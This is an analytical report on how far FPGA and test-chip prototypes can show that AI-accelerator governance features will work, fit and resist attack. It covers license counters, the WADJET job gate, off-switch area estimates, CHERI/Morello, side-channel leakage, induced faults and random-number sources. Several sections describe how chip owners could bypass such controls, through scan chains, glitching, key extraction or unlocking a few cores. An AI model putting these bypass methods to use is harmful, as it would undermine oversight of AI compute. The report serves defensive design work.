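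These choices largely determine whether the design fits. Wang and colleagues used an AMD V80 board, whose FPGA has 2.57 million lookup tables. Four small Vortex cores that each handle 32 threads would take up 43 percent of them. One core with resources like the A100's, which handles 2,048 threads, would take up 71 percent. Even this one core does not fit alongside the circuits that connect the FPGA to its host computer and simulate the memory.

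FoldSim gets around the limit by reusing the same logic for many identical parts. The eight-core GPU, for example, has 1,024 identical lanes for matrix arithmetic. FoldSim builds only four physical lanes, and each simulates 256 of the GPU's lanes in turn. For every simulated tick, a physical lane loads the stored values of the first simulated lane, computes the next values, saves them and moves on to the second. Each simulated tick therefore takes 256 FPGA ticks. At 150 MHz, the FPGA runs about 586,000 simulated ticks a second.

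All eight cores then fit in 36 percent of one FPGA, whereas a direct version would need almost six FPGAs. In 200 runs of each of two matrix-multiplication programs, the instruction and tick counts always matched those of the original design exactly. A university with one such board could add a license counter to every core and test it with real GPU programs, but simulating one minute of operation at 1.8 GHz would take about 51 hours.

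Eight cores are still only 7 percent of the A100's 108, and some behavior appears only in larger systems. Whangbo and colleagues simulated a server with up to 12 cores that forwarded network packets, and compared two ways of connecting the cores to memory, a crossbar and a ring. The network card could write to memory faster over the crossbar when few cores were active, but the ring was faster with more than six. A team that had tested only four cores would have chosen the slower design for 12. Similarly, an interlock might keep up with eight cores but delay traffic from 108.

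A small prototype also lacks the long distances of a large die. An 814 mm² chip needs extra registers along its longest wires because a signal can't cross it in one clock tick. A license might therefore reach some security blocks many ticks before others. Engineers can add such delays to the prototype, but they have to guess how long to make them.

Vortex also does not run Nvidia's firmware or drivers, so it can't show whether they would work with a new counter or contain a way around it. An emulator running Nvidia's real RTL and firmware could test that. But even an emulator can't show how far the supply voltage drops when thousands of multipliers start at once, because the RTL does not describe voltage.

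## Features inside the accelerator: what a prototype shows about function, area and speed

An accelerator maker would want evidence of five things before building in a license counter: the counter's logic is correct, nothing in the accelerator bypasses it, it fits on the chip, it can run at the accelerator's clock rate, and it reduces performance only slightly. A university can supply most of the evidence for the first with a computer and an FPGA. The other four depend more on the accelerator around the counter, and area and clock rate also depend on the manufacturing process.

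The table shows what a group can learn from each kind of test. "Software" covers everything that runs on an ordinary computer, including simulation, proof and layout tools.

| Claim | Software | FPGA | Mature-node chip | 7 nm test chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The logic is correct | Strong evidence; a proof covers every input | Strong evidence; real programs run for billions of ticks | Also tests reset and key storage in fixed silicon | Adds little |
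| Nothing bypasses it | Strong evidence, but only with the accelerator's complete RTL | Covers only the small accelerator on the FPGA | Covers only what is on the chip | Covers only what is on the chip, perhaps one core |
| It fits | Good estimate with the right PDK | Weak evidence | Exact for the old node, rough for others | Exact for the block and its local wiring |
| It meets the clock rate | Good prediction from a finished 7 nm layout | No evidence | No evidence | Measures the block and its neighbors, but not a full-size die |
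| It costs little performance | Tick counts for short programs | Tick counts for long programs | Tick counts at a low clock rate | Tick counts, speed and power for a small design |

### Why a proof about RTL carries over to any node

RTL contains no gate sizes, wire lengths or delays. If a prover establishes that the allowance can rise only after a valid license, the result therefore holds for every circuit that implements the same RTL, whether on an FPGA, at 130 nm or at 4 nm. A manufactured chip implements the RTL under four conditions:

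- Synthesis and layout preserved the logic. Equivalence checking can confirm this for each new layout.
- Every signal arrives before the next tick. Engineers have to establish this separately at each node, and an attacker who disturbs the clock or the supply voltage can make it false.
- The circuit starts in the state that the proof assumes. An FPGA can load starting values into its flip-flops from the bitstream, but flip-flops in fixed silicon hold unpredictable values until something resets them. A missing reset can therefore go unnoticed on an FPGA.
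- The parts that the proof takes for granted, such as memories, random-number generators and key storage, behave as the model assumes.

Timing results depend on gate and wire delays, which the RTL does not specify. Timing tools add up these delays along each path and compare the total with the clock period. A newer node changes the two delays by different factors, because transistors switch faster while thinner wires have more resistance. A path whose delay is mostly in gates at 130 nm may have most of its delay in wires at 7 nm, so no single factor converts a timing measurement from one node to the other.

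### WADJET, a working gate in front of an accelerator

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) combines a proof of this kind with tests on hardware. The system runs on a Zynq-7020, a chip that contains both an ordinary processor and FPGA logic. Part of the logic holds a small accelerator that multiplies matrices. Normally the processor starts a job by writing 12 values into the accelerator's registers, including the data addresses, the matrix sizes and finally a start bit. The accelerator runs whatever the registers contain, so faulty or hostile software can change an address or repeat an old job.

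WADJET adds a checkpoint, called a gate, between the processor and these registers. It works in four steps:

1. A separate board, the authority, encrypts the 12 writes and attaches a sequence number and a tag. The tag is a check value that only a holder of the secret key can compute.
2. The processor copies the sealed job into the gate. It doesn't have the key, so it can't change the job without invalidating the tag.
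3. The gate decrypts the job into a holding buffer, checks the tag, and checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before.
4. The gate records the new number and only then writes the 12 values to the accelerator, with the start bit last. A job that fails halfway can't run again.

The gate checks the whole job because writes that pass separate checks can still combine into a configuration nobody approved. El-Hadedy tested this in a software model with 11,000 mixtures, each taking its first writes from one approved job and the rest from another. With separate checks, 8,000 of the mixtures started the accelerator with an unapproved configuration, and the other 3,000 happened to match an approved job. The model released none of the mixtures when it checked whole jobs.

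The hardware tests used a 30-layer language model that sends 210 jobs to the accelerator per run. In 100 runs, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. It released none of the 14,700 attacks, of which 12,600 were altered jobs and 2,100 were exact repeats. After every rejection, it accepted a fresh approved job without a restart.

The 14,700 rejections test the logic around the encryption. They provide little evidence of the encryption's strength, which is supported instead by years of outside analysis of the standard cipher, Ascon. The evidence for the rejections comes mostly from the gate's own status register, because the processor can't read the accelerator's registers to confirm that nothing reached them. El-Hadedy compared the accelerator's output with a software reference for 1,980 approved jobs, and it matched every time.

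The proof covers cases that the attacks did not, such as a write that arrives while the gate is busy. In about 15 seconds, the prover checked 33 properties of the gate's RTL and ran 72 more checks on its buffers, allowing any sequence of bus inputs and any output from the cipher core. One property is that the gate never releases a job unless the core has reported a valid tag and the sequence number is new. El-Hadedy also planted 12 faults in the RTL, one at a time, and the proof failed each time, as it should. The proof assumes a single reset at the start and applies to the RTL, not to the placed and wired circuit.

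El-Hadedy lists four things that users have to trust:

- the authority that approves jobs
- the gate's logic and the FPGA configuration that contains it
- the startup software that loads and locks the secret key
- whatever controls the reset, clock and configuration of the FPGA logic

The last of these is a serious requirement, because a reset erases the gate's key and its record of used jobs. On the Zynq-7020, the processor's software can trigger a reset or load a different circuit, so a product would have to reserve those controls for trusted software, which the prototype doesn't do. The design also doesn't cover physical attacks, information leaks through power consumption, deliberately induced faults or denial of service. It doesn't protect data in memory either, so an operator could place different weights at an approved address and the gate would still release the job. A treaty inspector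 would need further evidence to determine which model a developer had trained.

A sealed job takes about 13 microseconds to start, compared with 3 for an unprotected one. The extra ten microseconds are 0.5 to 1.4 percent of the time this accelerator spends on a job. Most of the delay comes from copying the sealed job into the gate. The 13 microseconds don't include the time the authority needs to seal and deliver the job.

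The percentage would be higher on a faster accelerator. The shorter of the two job types ran for about 0.72 milliseconds. An accelerator 100 times as fast would finish it in about 7 microseconds, which is less than the added delay. A real design would use a faster gate, larger jobs or a queue to hide the delay, but each of these would need its own measurements. Other groups can't easily take those measurements with this design because its hardware files are not public.

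### Whether anything bypasses the feature

WADJET relies on its wiring to prevent bypass. The processor can address only the gate's registers, and the accelerator's registers exist only in the gate's own address space. An inspector can check this in the six-entry bus map.

This argument partly carries over to fixed silicon, and one weakness disappears, because nobody can load a different circuit into an ordinary accelerator. But a data-center GPU has many more routes to its arithmetic units than the Zynq design has. It contains debugging ports, several built-in processors with their own firmware, and scan chains, which link the chip's flip-flops so that the factory can read and set them during testing. A tester with access to a license counter's scan chain could write a large number into the allowance.

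Engineers can search for such routes with formal tools, but the search requires the complete RTL, which only the accelerator's maker has. A university can develop the method on an open design such as the Vortex GPU, but it can't search the accelerator itself.

An FPGA could still test part of the case for embedded off-switches. Petrie argues that an attacker would have to disable most of the thousands of security blocks, because a fault in any local part of the chip would spoil the computation. That may not be true if each block guards only one core, because an attacker could disable the blocks in ten cores and run work on those ten alone. A group could give every core of a Vortex GPU its own blocks, unlock a few cores, and measure how much useful work the software can still do. If unlocking a tenth of the cores allows a tenth of the work, some blocks need to guard parts that all cores share,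 such as the routes to memory.

### Petrie's area estimate, reworked

Petrie's off-switch exists only as a paper design, so its area is an estimate. The calculation is short:

```
9,000 gates × 4 transistors     = 36,000, rounded up to 40,000 per block
40,000 × 10,000 blocks          = 400 million transistors
400 million / 80 billion (H100) = 0.5 percent
```

Ansari repeats the resulting figure of less than 1 percent, which depends mainly on the 9,000 gates for checking signatures. That gate count comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which describes an actual processor design of 8,958 gate equivalents at 130 nm. But the processor works with 163-bit numbers, which give about 80 bits of security, and current standards require at least 112.

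Longer keys need more hardware. The processor in Wenger, Feldhofer and Felber (2010), which computes signatures with 192-bit numbers, needs 11,686 gate equivalents. A 256-bit version would be larger, and signature checking usually also needs a hashing circuit. The 128-bit random number and a 32-bit allowance need 160 flip-flops. At about 20 transistors each, these take up 3,200 of the 4,000 transistors that remain after the signature checker, leaving about 800 for the rest of the block.

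Speed is less of a problem. Wenger and Hutter's processor takes 285,000 clock cycles for its main operation, and checking a signature requires about two of these operations. At 1.8 GHz, the check would take about a third of a millisecond, which hardly matters for a license that lasts a day.

The 0.5 percent is also a share of transistors, not of area. About 98 million transistors fit in each square millimeter of an H100, but that average includes memory, which packs transistors more tightly than logic does. The estimate leaves out several other things:

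- **Routing.** Every block needs wires to the logic it guards. It also needs a connection to a network that collects random numbers from all the blocks and returns licenses to them. In crowded regions, these wires can push other circuits farther apart.
- **Clocking.** The new flip-flops need a clock signal, which takes wiring, amplifying cells and power.
- **Testing.** The allowance is zero at power-on, so the factory can't test the guarded logic without valid licenses or a special test mode. A test mode is a possible bypass, so the maker has to disable it permanently before sale.
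- **Yield.** A defect in a block can disable working logic around it.

The table adds rough allowances for the first three items and for a larger signature checker. The multipliers are guesses meant to show the scale.

| Change | Multiplier | Share of an H100's area |
|---|---:|---:|
| Petrie's estimate | | 0.5% |
| 20,000 gates per block, for longer keys and hashing | 2 | 1.0% |
| Logic and its wiring only half as dense as the chip's average | 2 | 2.0% |
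| Clocking, test circuits and the license network | 1.25 | 2.5% |

The blocks would then take up about 20 mm², or 2.5 percent of the chip, which is five times Petrie's estimate. At Epoch AI's figure of about $450 for a good B200 die of similar size, that area is worth about $11. A designer could also use fewer blocks. Petrie assumes 1,000 per chip in a separate calculation about random numbers, which would take up a tenth of the area. The claim that the blocks are small therefore still holds, but the figure of "less than 1 percent" remains unproven for 10,000 of them.

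The extra area would hardly affect yield. If random defects leave 60 percent of dies working, making the die 2.5 percent larger lowers that to about 59 percent. Unreliable blocks could be a bigger problem. If one block in a million failed to generate random numbers properly, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a bad one.

Test chips could measure this failure rate only roughly. The smallest 7 nm slot has room for about 3,000 blocks, so 40 chips would contain about 120,000. If all of them worked, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 40,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, 22 percent of accelerators would have at least one bad block. Makers can often switch off a faulty core and sell the chip anyway, but this wouldn't help if the bad block guarded a shared route to memory.

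Petrie also proposes a second type of block in case someone breaks the signature scheme. It uses AES, a standard cipher in which both sides share a secret key. Petrie gives the area of a protected AES core as 20 µm² at 40 nm, citing *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). A simple gate at 40 nm takes up about 0.75 µm², so 20 µm² has room for fewer than 30 gates, which is far too few for AES.

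Other designs confirm that Petrie's figure is wrong. Lan, of Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research, calls a fabricated 40 nm AES core of 1,800 µm² tiny, yet its area is 90 times Petrie's figure. Protection against attackers who read secrets from power consumption takes extra circuitry. *Domain-Oriented Masking* (2016) reports a protected design of about 6,000 gate equivalents, or roughly 4,500 µm² at 40 nm, which is more than 200 times Petrie's figure.

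Petrie concludes that tens of thousands of AES blocks would fit in less than 1 percent of a modern accelerator. At 6,000 gates each, 10,000 blocks would contain 240 million transistors, or 0.3 percent of an H100's total, and 30,000 blocks would contain 0.9 percent. By transistor count, the conclusion therefore holds only narrowly, before adding key storage, random-number generators and wiring. With the table's allowances for density and overhead, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.75 percent of the area, and 30,000 would take up more than 2 percent. This doesn't affect the main design, which doesn't use AES.

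### How designers scale area between nodes

Synthesizing the feature with a real PDK would replace such guesses, but a group also needs the accelerator's area at the same node and often has to estimate it. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works. It presents a monitor that watches statistics such as the number of zeros in each layer's output to detect when an attacker has changed bits in a model's stored weights. A usage meter or workload attestation feature might collect similar statistics.

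The smallest version of the monitor takes up 0.08 mm² after synthesis at 28 nm. The comparison chip, an academic accelerator called Eyeriss, has an area of 12.25 mm² at 65 nm. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that area shrinks with the square of the node name:

```
12.25 mm² × (28 / 65)² = 2.27 mm²
0.08 / 2.27            = 3.5 percent
```

For three larger neural networks, the accelerator's estimated size was scaled up with a formula based on the amount of arithmetic. The overhead stayed below 4 percent in each case.

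This method has two errors, which affect the monitor's share of the area in opposite ways. Real chips usually shrink less than the square rule predicts, because memories and input/output circuits shrink more slowly than logic. The accelerator at 28 nm would then be larger than 2.27 mm², and the monitor's share smaller. But the monitor's 0.08 mm² comes from synthesis, before layout, and the finished monitor would need extra room for wiring, which would raise its share.

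The square rule is even less reliable at advanced nodes, where the names no longer correspond to dimensions. Nvidia's 7 nm A100 has about 65 million transistors per mm². For the H100, made in a process that TSMC classes as 4 nm, the rule predicts 199 million, about twice the real figure of 98 million. A group that scaled a 28 nm accelerator down to 4 nm this way would greatly underestimate its area. It would do better to synthesize the feature and an open accelerator core with the same PDK and report the ratio of their areas. Even that ratio changes from node to node if one design contains much more memory than the other.

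FPGA utilization is a worse guide. WADJET's gate needs 75 percent as many lookup tables as its accelerator, but this ratio overstates the gate's overhead. The accelerator also uses all 140 of the chip's memory blocks and 60 percent of its arithmetic blocks, while the gate uses none of either.

Rahaman and colleagues also report that the monitor detects up to 98 percent of attacks on image models. That figure comes from a combination of three machine-learning methods that ran as software on a GPU. The area figure comes from the circuit they synthesized, a much smaller neural network trained to imitate the software detector. Nobody has yet tested the complete monitor on an FPGA or in silicon. The monitor adds about 10 percent to a model's running time, or about 6 percent with fewer counters. For a commercial accelerator, that delay would be a stronger objection than the monitor's use of 4 percent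 of the area.

### Clock rate

WADJET runs at 125 MHz, which gives each signal 8 nanoseconds to arrive. At 1.8 GHz, the speed of a fast accelerator, each signal would have 0.56 nanoseconds. The FPGA result doesn't show whether the gate could meet that limit, because delays on an FPGA come mostly from programmable wiring that a fixed chip doesn't have.

A group can make a useful prediction of a feature's speed without making a chip. With access to a 7 nm or 16 nm test-chip kit, it can lay out the feature beside an open core and run the same timing analysis a company would use, covering the slowest expected transistors, low voltage and high temperature. It can then use a test chip to check the prediction and measure how much speed varies between samples.

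Designers can also choose a feature whose timing requirements are easy to meet. The license counter's allowance is available before the next operation arrives, so the counter can compute one clock cycle early whether to allow that operation and store the answer in a flip-flop. This adds only one gate's delay to the guarded path. Petrie suggests placing blocks where signals already have time to spare, but concedes that thousands of them could complicate the layout. Finding out by how much requires access to the accelerator's full layout.

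### CHERI and Morello, a test of FPGA-era predictions

CHERI, a security feature developed at the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, has already gone from university FPGAs to a 7 nm chip. It replaces each 64-bit pointer, the number a program uses to find data in memory, with a 128-bit "capability" that also records which stretch of memory the program may use and for what purpose. A 129th bit marks the capability as genuine. If a program tries to read outside that memory, the processor stops it.

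The early CHERI processors were FPGA designs based on MIPS, a simple and well-known architecture (*Biting the CHERI bullet*, 2025). Cambridge began working with the chip designer Arm in 2014, but the most advanced CHERI processor before Arm's own was a dual-core FPGA design that ran at 50 MHz and was comparable in structure to a mid-1990s processor. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) judged the FPGA design neither fast nor realistic enough for detailed performance analysis.

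Arm then added CHERI to a modern server processor, the Neoverse N1, and had the resulting chip, Morello, made in TSMC's 7 nm process. According to *Creating the Morello Technology Demonstrator* (Inskip, 2022), work on the specification began in mid-2019, the layout was final in May 2021, and the first wafers were ready at the end of August. The chip has four cores and an area of 109.9 mm².

The predictions about function held. Before tapeout, Arm loaded Morello's RTL onto FPGAs and booted several operating systems, and the same kinds of system later ran on the chip. Researchers also proved that no program can give itself more access than it started with. *Arm Morello Evaluation Platform* (Grisenthwaite, 2022) reports that this work uncovered three security problems before tapeout. The proof covers the specification of the processor's instructions, so Arm still had to test that the RTL followed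 the specification.

The FPGA processors could not settle how CHERI would affect area or clock rate. Arm's engineers worried that checking a pointer's limits would slow down memory access, which is often among the slowest paths in a processor, but Morello reached its target of 2.5 GHz. *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (Watson, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the added area was less than 6 percent of the cores and their caches. The baseline includes support for old 32-bit programs, which Morello leaves out, so CHERI itself may add slightly more. Arm also had to change the on-chip network and the memory controllers to carry the 129th bit, which a prototype of the processor core alone would not have shown.

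**Performance.** Here the first chip fell well short. Grisenthwaite gave CHERI's usual slowdown as 0 to 5 percent, with more for programs that use many pointers. Watson and colleagues measured an average of 28 percent on seven standard test programs. They then removed the causes one at a time:

| Version | Average slowdown |
|---|---:|
| Morello as manufactured, with full protection | 28.0% |
| Software changed to avoid a stall after jumps, with weaker protection | 15.0% |
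| Hardware also changed to remove a stall when storing capabilities | 7.4% |
| Larger queue for data on its way to memory | 5.7% |
| Estimate for a fully optimized design | 1.8–3.0% |

Most of the slowdown came from how Arm fitted CHERI into this particular processor, the N1. For example, the N1 predicts where a program will jump next, but Arm didn't have time to make it predict the new memory limits too. A simple FPGA processor could not have shown how CHERI would interact with the N1's predictor and queues. The 1.8 to 3.0 percent figure is still a projection, since nobody has manufactured the optimized design.

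*Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) compared ordinary and fully protected programs on the real Morello chip and found much larger differences in speed than expected. One drawback is inherent in CHERI. Its capabilities are twice as long as ordinary pointers, so a cache holds only half as many. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) confirmed this in measurements on the chip.

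All the slowdowns in the table, including the 28 percent figure, come from FPGA measurements. Watson and colleagues loaded Morello's own RTL onto several FPGAs running at about 10 MHz and counted clock ticks. They report that the results for these programs match the chip's very closely. An FPGA can therefore measure performance accurately if it runs the real processor's RTL. The earlier FPGA work lacked that RTL, and Arm had few CHERI programs to use in tuning the design.

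The chip was much faster than the FPGAs. One set of test programs took about a week on the FPGAs, while the same number of clock ticks would take about 40 minutes at 2.5 GHz. In the first year or so, more than 70 organizations adapted an estimated 100 million lines of code to Morello. The engineers found the two hardware problems in the table by measuring these larger workloads, then tested the fixes on FPGAs without making another chip.

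A license counter changes a processor much less than CHERI does, so its slowdown may well be smaller. But measuring no slowdown on Vortex would not show whether the counter slows an H100, just as CHERI prototypes before Morello did not show how much CHERI would slow a high-performance commercial processor. Someone would have to add the counter to the H100's RTL and count the clock cycles there.

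## Resistance to physical attack: how far measurements on FPGAs and old nodes carry over

Clock-tick counts, even from the H100's own RTL, measure only the delay that a license counter adds when the owner doesn't tamper with it. But the owner supplies the chip's power and cooling, can take it to a laboratory, and may be the party that the counter restricts. Whether the counter withstands a physical attack depends on currents, delays and physical structures that RTL does not describe. FPGAs and old test chips differ from an accelerator in all of these.

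### The owner as adversary

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covert setting, they spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery. In an open setting, they don't care who notices. Petrie designs his off-switch mainly against a secret project with $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips, or up to $100,000 per chip. His more ambitious case is a government that attacks openly.

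An attacker has a one-time cost to find a method and a further cost to use it on each chip. The owner of 100,000 accelerators can afford to destroy dozens while looking for a method, so a treaty partner mostly needs to know the cost of attacking each additional chip. Petrie and Aarne find this cost hard to estimate even for the best existing enclosures.

Governance features also differ in what they have to protect. A usage meter or location check signs its reports with a secret key. Anyone who copies the key can sign false reports, or load it into a second chip that answers location challenges from somewhere else. Petrie's main license counter contains only a public key, so an attacker has no secret to steal and has to change what the counter does, by causing a fault or editing the circuit.

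Most research on tampering concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. O'Gara and colleagues note that nobody has extensively tested existing protections on AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts, run at gigahertz speeds and use advanced packaging. They suggest FPGAs as a starting point if chip designers won't cooperate.

### Leakage through power and emissions

Transistors draw extra current when they switch, so a chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on the data it processes. An attacker can record either signal during many encryptions (each recording is called a trace) and check which guess at the key best predicts the variation. The number of traces needed grows roughly as 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation between prediction and measurement. If noise halves the correlation, the attacker needs about four times as many traces.

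An FPGA usually makes this leakage look worse than it would be in an accelerator. Its signals drive long programmable wires, which is one reason for the higher switching power that Kuon and Rose measured. A small prototype also lacks the thousands of other circuits whose activity would partly hide the leakage. A 130 nm test chip tends to overstate the leakage too, because its larger transistors move more charge and fewer other circuits are active around them. Neither tendency is strong enough to guarantee that an accelerator would leak less than the prototype.

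Tavva, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Evaluation using Multi-FPGA Systems*, compared FPGAs with a manufactured chip by running unprotected AES encryption software on BOOM, an open-source processor, and on the P550, a commercial processor similar to the four-core BOOM. They also developed a way to split a design between two FPGAs that puts the circuits that leak most together on the FPGA being measured. The table shows how many traces they needed to recover the key.

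| Processor | Noiseless simulation | Two FPGAs, ordinary split | Two FPGAs, leaky circuits together | Manufactured chip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-core BOOM | 300 | 43,000 | 12,000 | |
| Four-core BOOM | 800 | 111,000 | 66,000 | |
| Four-core P550 | | | | about 100,000 |

The P550's figure falls between the two for the four-core design on FPGAs, but it is for all 16 bytes of the key, while the FPGA figures are for one. In a single attack on the P550, most bytes took about 60,000 traces or fewer, which is close to the lower FPGA figure. With the traces in random order, the correct value still ranked only fifth on average after 80,000. The setups also differed, so the similarity may be partly luck. Tavva and colleagues measured the FPGA with a sensor inside it and the P550 with a probe on its power supply. They also ran the P550 at 500 MHz instead of 1.4 GHz because they had removed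 its heatsink.

The differences between FPGA setups are more informative. The same one-core design took 49,000 traces on a single FPGA and 12,000 when split to concentrate the leakage. The RTL was identical, so the physical arrangement alone accounted for the fourfold difference. Tavva and colleagues conclude that absolute trace counts do not transfer directly to fixed silicon. If a usage meter's key survives 50,000 traces on an FPGA, that result applies to the setup tested, and the group that built the meter can't promise the same for an accelerator.

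### OpenTitan before and after manufacture

A common defense is masking. To protect a secret bit s, the circuit generates a random bit r and processes r and s ⊕ r separately (⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ). Each looks random on its own, so the power used to process it reveals nothing about s. The protection can fail if the two meet in the same part of the circuit, even briefly.

OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust, masks its AES circuit this way. It is the best public case for comparing platforms, because engineers tested the design on FPGAs and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton then manufactured it. The complete chip design fits on one mid-sized FPGA, according to OpenTitan's *Getting Started* guide to leakage tests. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) dates the tapeout to 2023.

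The first FPGA experiments showed substantial leakage from the masked AES, according to a code note, Open Se Cura's *[aes] Improve DOM S-Box*. New inputs and random bits were mixing with values left over from the previous step, so the engineers added registers that hold each value back until the circuit needs it.

This is the best argument for testing on FPGAs. The mistake was in the order of operations in the RTL, so a manufactured chip could have leaked too. A group that traces a failed FPGA test to its RTL has found a flaw in the design itself, however much the FPGA's wiring and power supply differ from an accelerator's.

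Some failures come from the FPGA itself, because its design software packs several gates into each lookup table and may combine values that the RTL kept apart. Gigerl's doctoral thesis presents a tool for finding leakage that FPGA synthesis introduces. Synthesis for a factory process can also cause leakage. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification* explains that synthesis reorders and merges logic, which can break the masking and still leave a circuit that computes the right answers. An ordinary equivalence check would not detect this. The chip's gates therefore need their own check, even if the design passes on an FPGA.

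lowRISC, the nonprofit company that coordinates OpenTitan, uses two open-source programs for this. CocoAlma proves that the separated values never combine anywhere in the circuit. PROLEAD simulates the gates with fixed and random inputs and tests whether their values reveal which is which. Researchers who analyzed OpenTitan with PROLEAD also pointed out a possible weakness in the generator of its masking bits. lowRISC replaced the generator before the first production chip.

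lowRISC still measures leakage on FPGAs before closing a design and again before tapeout. One standard test compares traces recorded with fixed and random inputs:

```
t = (mean_fixed − mean_random) / √(var_fixed/n_fixed + var_random/n_random)
```

A large t-statistic indicates leakage. With 100 times as many traces, the same small leak produces a t ten times as large, so a design can pass with one million traces and fail with 100 million. lowRISC reports that small changes in the bitstream can make results inconsistent, and that the cause of a leak is hard to find from measurements of a whole FPGA.

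lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Physical Security Testing Framework* lists higher background noise and clock jitter among the features of manufactured chips that an FPGA test leaves out. According to the OpenTitan datasheet, the first production chip has a deliberately irregular 100 MHz clock, which makes traces harder to line up. Noise and jitter both make an attack harder, so FPGA tests are conservative in this respect. But a circuit that passes when tested alone may still leak through its connections to the rest of the chip, and only a test of the whole chip would reveal that.

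lowRISC says that its partners' attacks on the silicon helped to validate its methods. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes laboratory tests of engineering and production chips for power leakage, laser faults and light emission. The German institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* adds that the work led to several hardening measures. So the laboratory still found things to improve after the proofs, simulations and FPGA tests. Neither organization's account gives trace counts for the two platforms, so nobody outside can work out how well the FPGA results predicted the silicon. Outside researchers also can't simply buy the chips and compare, because Nuvoton's parts are not on the open market, according to lowRISC.

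### Induced faults

Attackers can make a flip-flop store the wrong value by disturbing the chip's supply voltage or by aiming a laser or electromagnetic pulse at the chip. One wrong bit in a license counter could make a forged license look valid.

lowRISC does not test faults on FPGAs at all, because the results are often inaccurate and don't carry over to the chip. There are physical reasons for this. A voltage drop first affects the signal with the least time to spare, and an FPGA's wiring changes which signal that is. In many FPGAs, a fault can also corrupt the memory that defines the circuit, which fixed silicon doesn't have. An FPGA can therefore look either weaker or stronger than the final chip.

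A 130 nm chip has fixed gates, but they are much larger than those on a modern chip. SKY130 fits about 60,000 cells into a square millimeter, or roughly 17 µm² per cell. At the H100's average density, a flip-flop of 20 transistors would take up about 0.2 µm². A laser spot one micrometer wide fits inside one cell on SKY130 but covers several flip-flops on the H100. Tests at 130 nm therefore overstate how precisely an attacker could target a single bit on a chip like the H100. They may also miss faults that change several neighboring bits at once, which a circuit designed to catch single errors might not detect.

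Simulation can give better evidence about whether a design detects a fault. *SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) turns the gates into a logical formula and searches for faults that change the output without raising an alarm. It showed that single faults in the round counter and some control circuits of OpenTitan's AES block, which then had no fault protection, could break the encryption. The team added protections and repeated the analysis. Another formal method found a flaw in OpenTitan's paired processor cores, which check each other's results, and lowRISC fixed the flaw before tapeout.

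*Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) notes that emulators can run far larger sets of bit-flip tests than simulators. The findings apply at any node if engineers repeat the tests on the final gates. They show what happens after a bit flips, but not how often a laboratory could flip it.

That frequency matters for Petrie's off-switch. He argues that glitches are unreliable and that an attacker would need them to work on thousands of blocks. Suppose a glitch has a 1 in 10 chance of defeating any one block. It would defeat ten independent blocks together once in 10 billion attempts, but once in ten attempts if the blocks share a power line and respond alike. Petrie proposes randomizing the timing of the checks to keep blocks from failing together. A university could measure how well this works on a test chip with a few dozen blocks, though the results would differ on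 an accelerator because its power network is different.

Designers can also add sensors that erase keys when the clock stops or the voltage changes. Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) found in *Chypothermia* that such sensors can fail in the cold while the chip keeps its data. They added a recent clock sensor to an FPGA version of OpenTitan and stopped the clock without triggering erasure.

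The direction of this effect depends on the node. Older transistors switch faster in the cold, while those below about 28 nm tend to switch more slowly. Some sensors work by timing a delay, so cold could shift their readings one way on a 130 nm test chip and the opposite way on an accelerator. Khojasteh Dana and colleagues built a sensor that heats itself, and it withstood the attack. Accelerator makers may also be able to design a data-center chip to treat cold itself as an attack. It could respond to much milder cold than the military drones among the paper's examples, which have to tolerate temperatures down to about −40°C.

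### Random numbers, unclonable functions and permanent memory

Each of Petrie's security blocks generates a 128-bit random number for every license request, so that an owner can't reuse an old license. The randomness comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose timing varies slightly because of electrical noise. On an FPGA the loop runs through lookup tables and programmable wires, so its speed and noise differ from those of fixed gates and can change whenever the design software moves the loop. The generator may therefore perform better or worse on an FPGA than it would on the accelerator. A 130 nm chip has a loop of fixed gates, but its noise and voltage still differ from those at an advanced node.

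An FPGA can test the digital logic around the random number generator. The OpenTitan documentation lists this logic separately from the noise source and also lists an emulated source. Emulated bits are enough to check how the logic handles random numbers, but they provide no evidence that a real source is unpredictable.

A weak source could undermine the off-switch. Petrie assumes up to 36 trillion earlier licenses:

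```
full randomness:          36 × 10¹² / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵
half a bit for each bit:  36 × 10¹² / 2⁶⁴  ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶
```

In the second case, someone who had kept all those licenses and could restart a block freely would find a match after about 500,000 attempts. A group therefore needs to measure the generator in the accelerator's own process, including while deliberately varying its temperature and voltage. Petrie suggests combining several sources in case an attacker biases one.

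A physically unclonable function must produce a value that differs from chip to chip but stays the same each time it is read on one chip. Measurements of these two properties on an FPGA describe the FPGA maker's transistors. Random differences between neighboring transistors grow as the transistors shrink, so measurements on 130 nm chips may underestimate how distinct the values would be at an advanced node. The values may not be more repeatable there, because noise and operating voltage also change.

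Even a very reliable function may not resist tampering. O'Gara and colleagues point out that functions based on ordinary memory cells do not protect the rest of the chip. Petrie and Aarne add that the chip must read the value out to use it, and a laboratory may be able to capture it then.

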